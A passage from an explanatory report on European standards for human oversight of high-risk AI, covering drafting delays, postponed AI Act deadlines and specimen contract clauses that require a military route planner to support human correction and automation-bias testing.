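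Drafting has been slow. National experts received a working draft of the trustworthiness standard in November 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). The part on human oversight was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, published by DIN, includes all three forms of rule, with design requirements for functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, an analysis of risk scenarios and of the time people have to react, and a clause on testing for automation bias. If the final version keeps that clause, suppliers of high-risk systems will have a European standard that treats automation bias as something to test, which the older human factors standards leave mostly to training.

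To speed up the work, the European standards bodies announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee warned that the accelerated procedure could undermine consensus. The European Ombudsman has also handled a complaint about the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the committee.

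The EU also postponed the legal deadlines, partly so that companies would have the standards first. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The committee had less than three months after the comment period to meet its own target. If it finished six months late, providers of stand-alone systems would have about five months to apply the final text.

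### Specimen clauses for the route planner

The buyer of the military planner has to write its protections into the contract. These clauses tie each requirement to a document and a checkpoint. The figures are illustrative. A lawyer would need to add remedies, such as withholding the final payment until the planner meets clauses 6 and 9.

| | Clause | Evidence | When the buyer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
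| 1 | The contractor shall carry out the SAE 6906A requirements listed by number in Annex A and meet the MIL-STD-1472H paragraphs listed in Annex B. | Human factors programme plan | Requirements review |
| 2 | Before drawing any screen, the contractor shall interview at least nine users, three from each role, about difficult cases. | Decision table and interview notes | Preliminary design review |
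| 3 | The contractor shall link each row of the decision table to a requirement, a design feature or a training measure, or give a written reason for rejecting it. | Tracing record | Every design review |
| 4 | The planner shall let a logistician limit the load on any bridge, and shall not propose a route that breaks the limit. | Demonstration | Critical design review |
| 5 | On routes that the buyer selects, the planner shall warn about at least 90% of the unsafe ones and no more than 10% of the safe ones. | Software test report | Before the trial |
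| 6 | In a trial with 24 logisticians who had no part in the design, the planner shall enable them to correct at least 70% of badly wrong routes and to succeed overall at least as often as by hand. | Report on every trial, including failed ones | Before acceptance |
| 7 | The contractor shall not install an update until the buyer has accepted a list of the test routes on which the old and new versions differ. | Comparison report | Before each update |
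| 8 | The contractor shall treat the use of any setting in the software as normal use when it analyses errors. | Error analysis | Closeout |
| 9 | The contractor shall not put the planner into service while any human factors issue that the buyer has classed as critical remains open. | Closeout report | Final decision to enter service |

Clause 9 closes the loophole in the FAA's wording. Under clause 6, the planner in the earlier invented trial would fail, because logisticians succeeded with only 40% of its badly wrong routes. A developer should aim well above the 70% minimum. Assuming independent judgements, if the trial includes 96 judgements of badly wrong routes and the logisticians' true success rate is exactly 70%, the planner would fail about half the time. The true rate would need to be about 78% for the planner to have a 95% chance of passing.

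Clause 4 gives the logistician a way to pass on the engineer's phoned warning about the bridge, but it doesn't help if the logistician is too busy to enter it. Clause 6 gives the buyer some idea of how often a bad route would get through in that case.

Clause 3 obliges the developer to respond to the finding that logisticians learn the roads by planning routes, but it does not bind the unit that uses the planner. SAE 6906A also excludes the government's own activities, so the unit would have to require regular manual route planning in its standing orders and name the officer who checks it.
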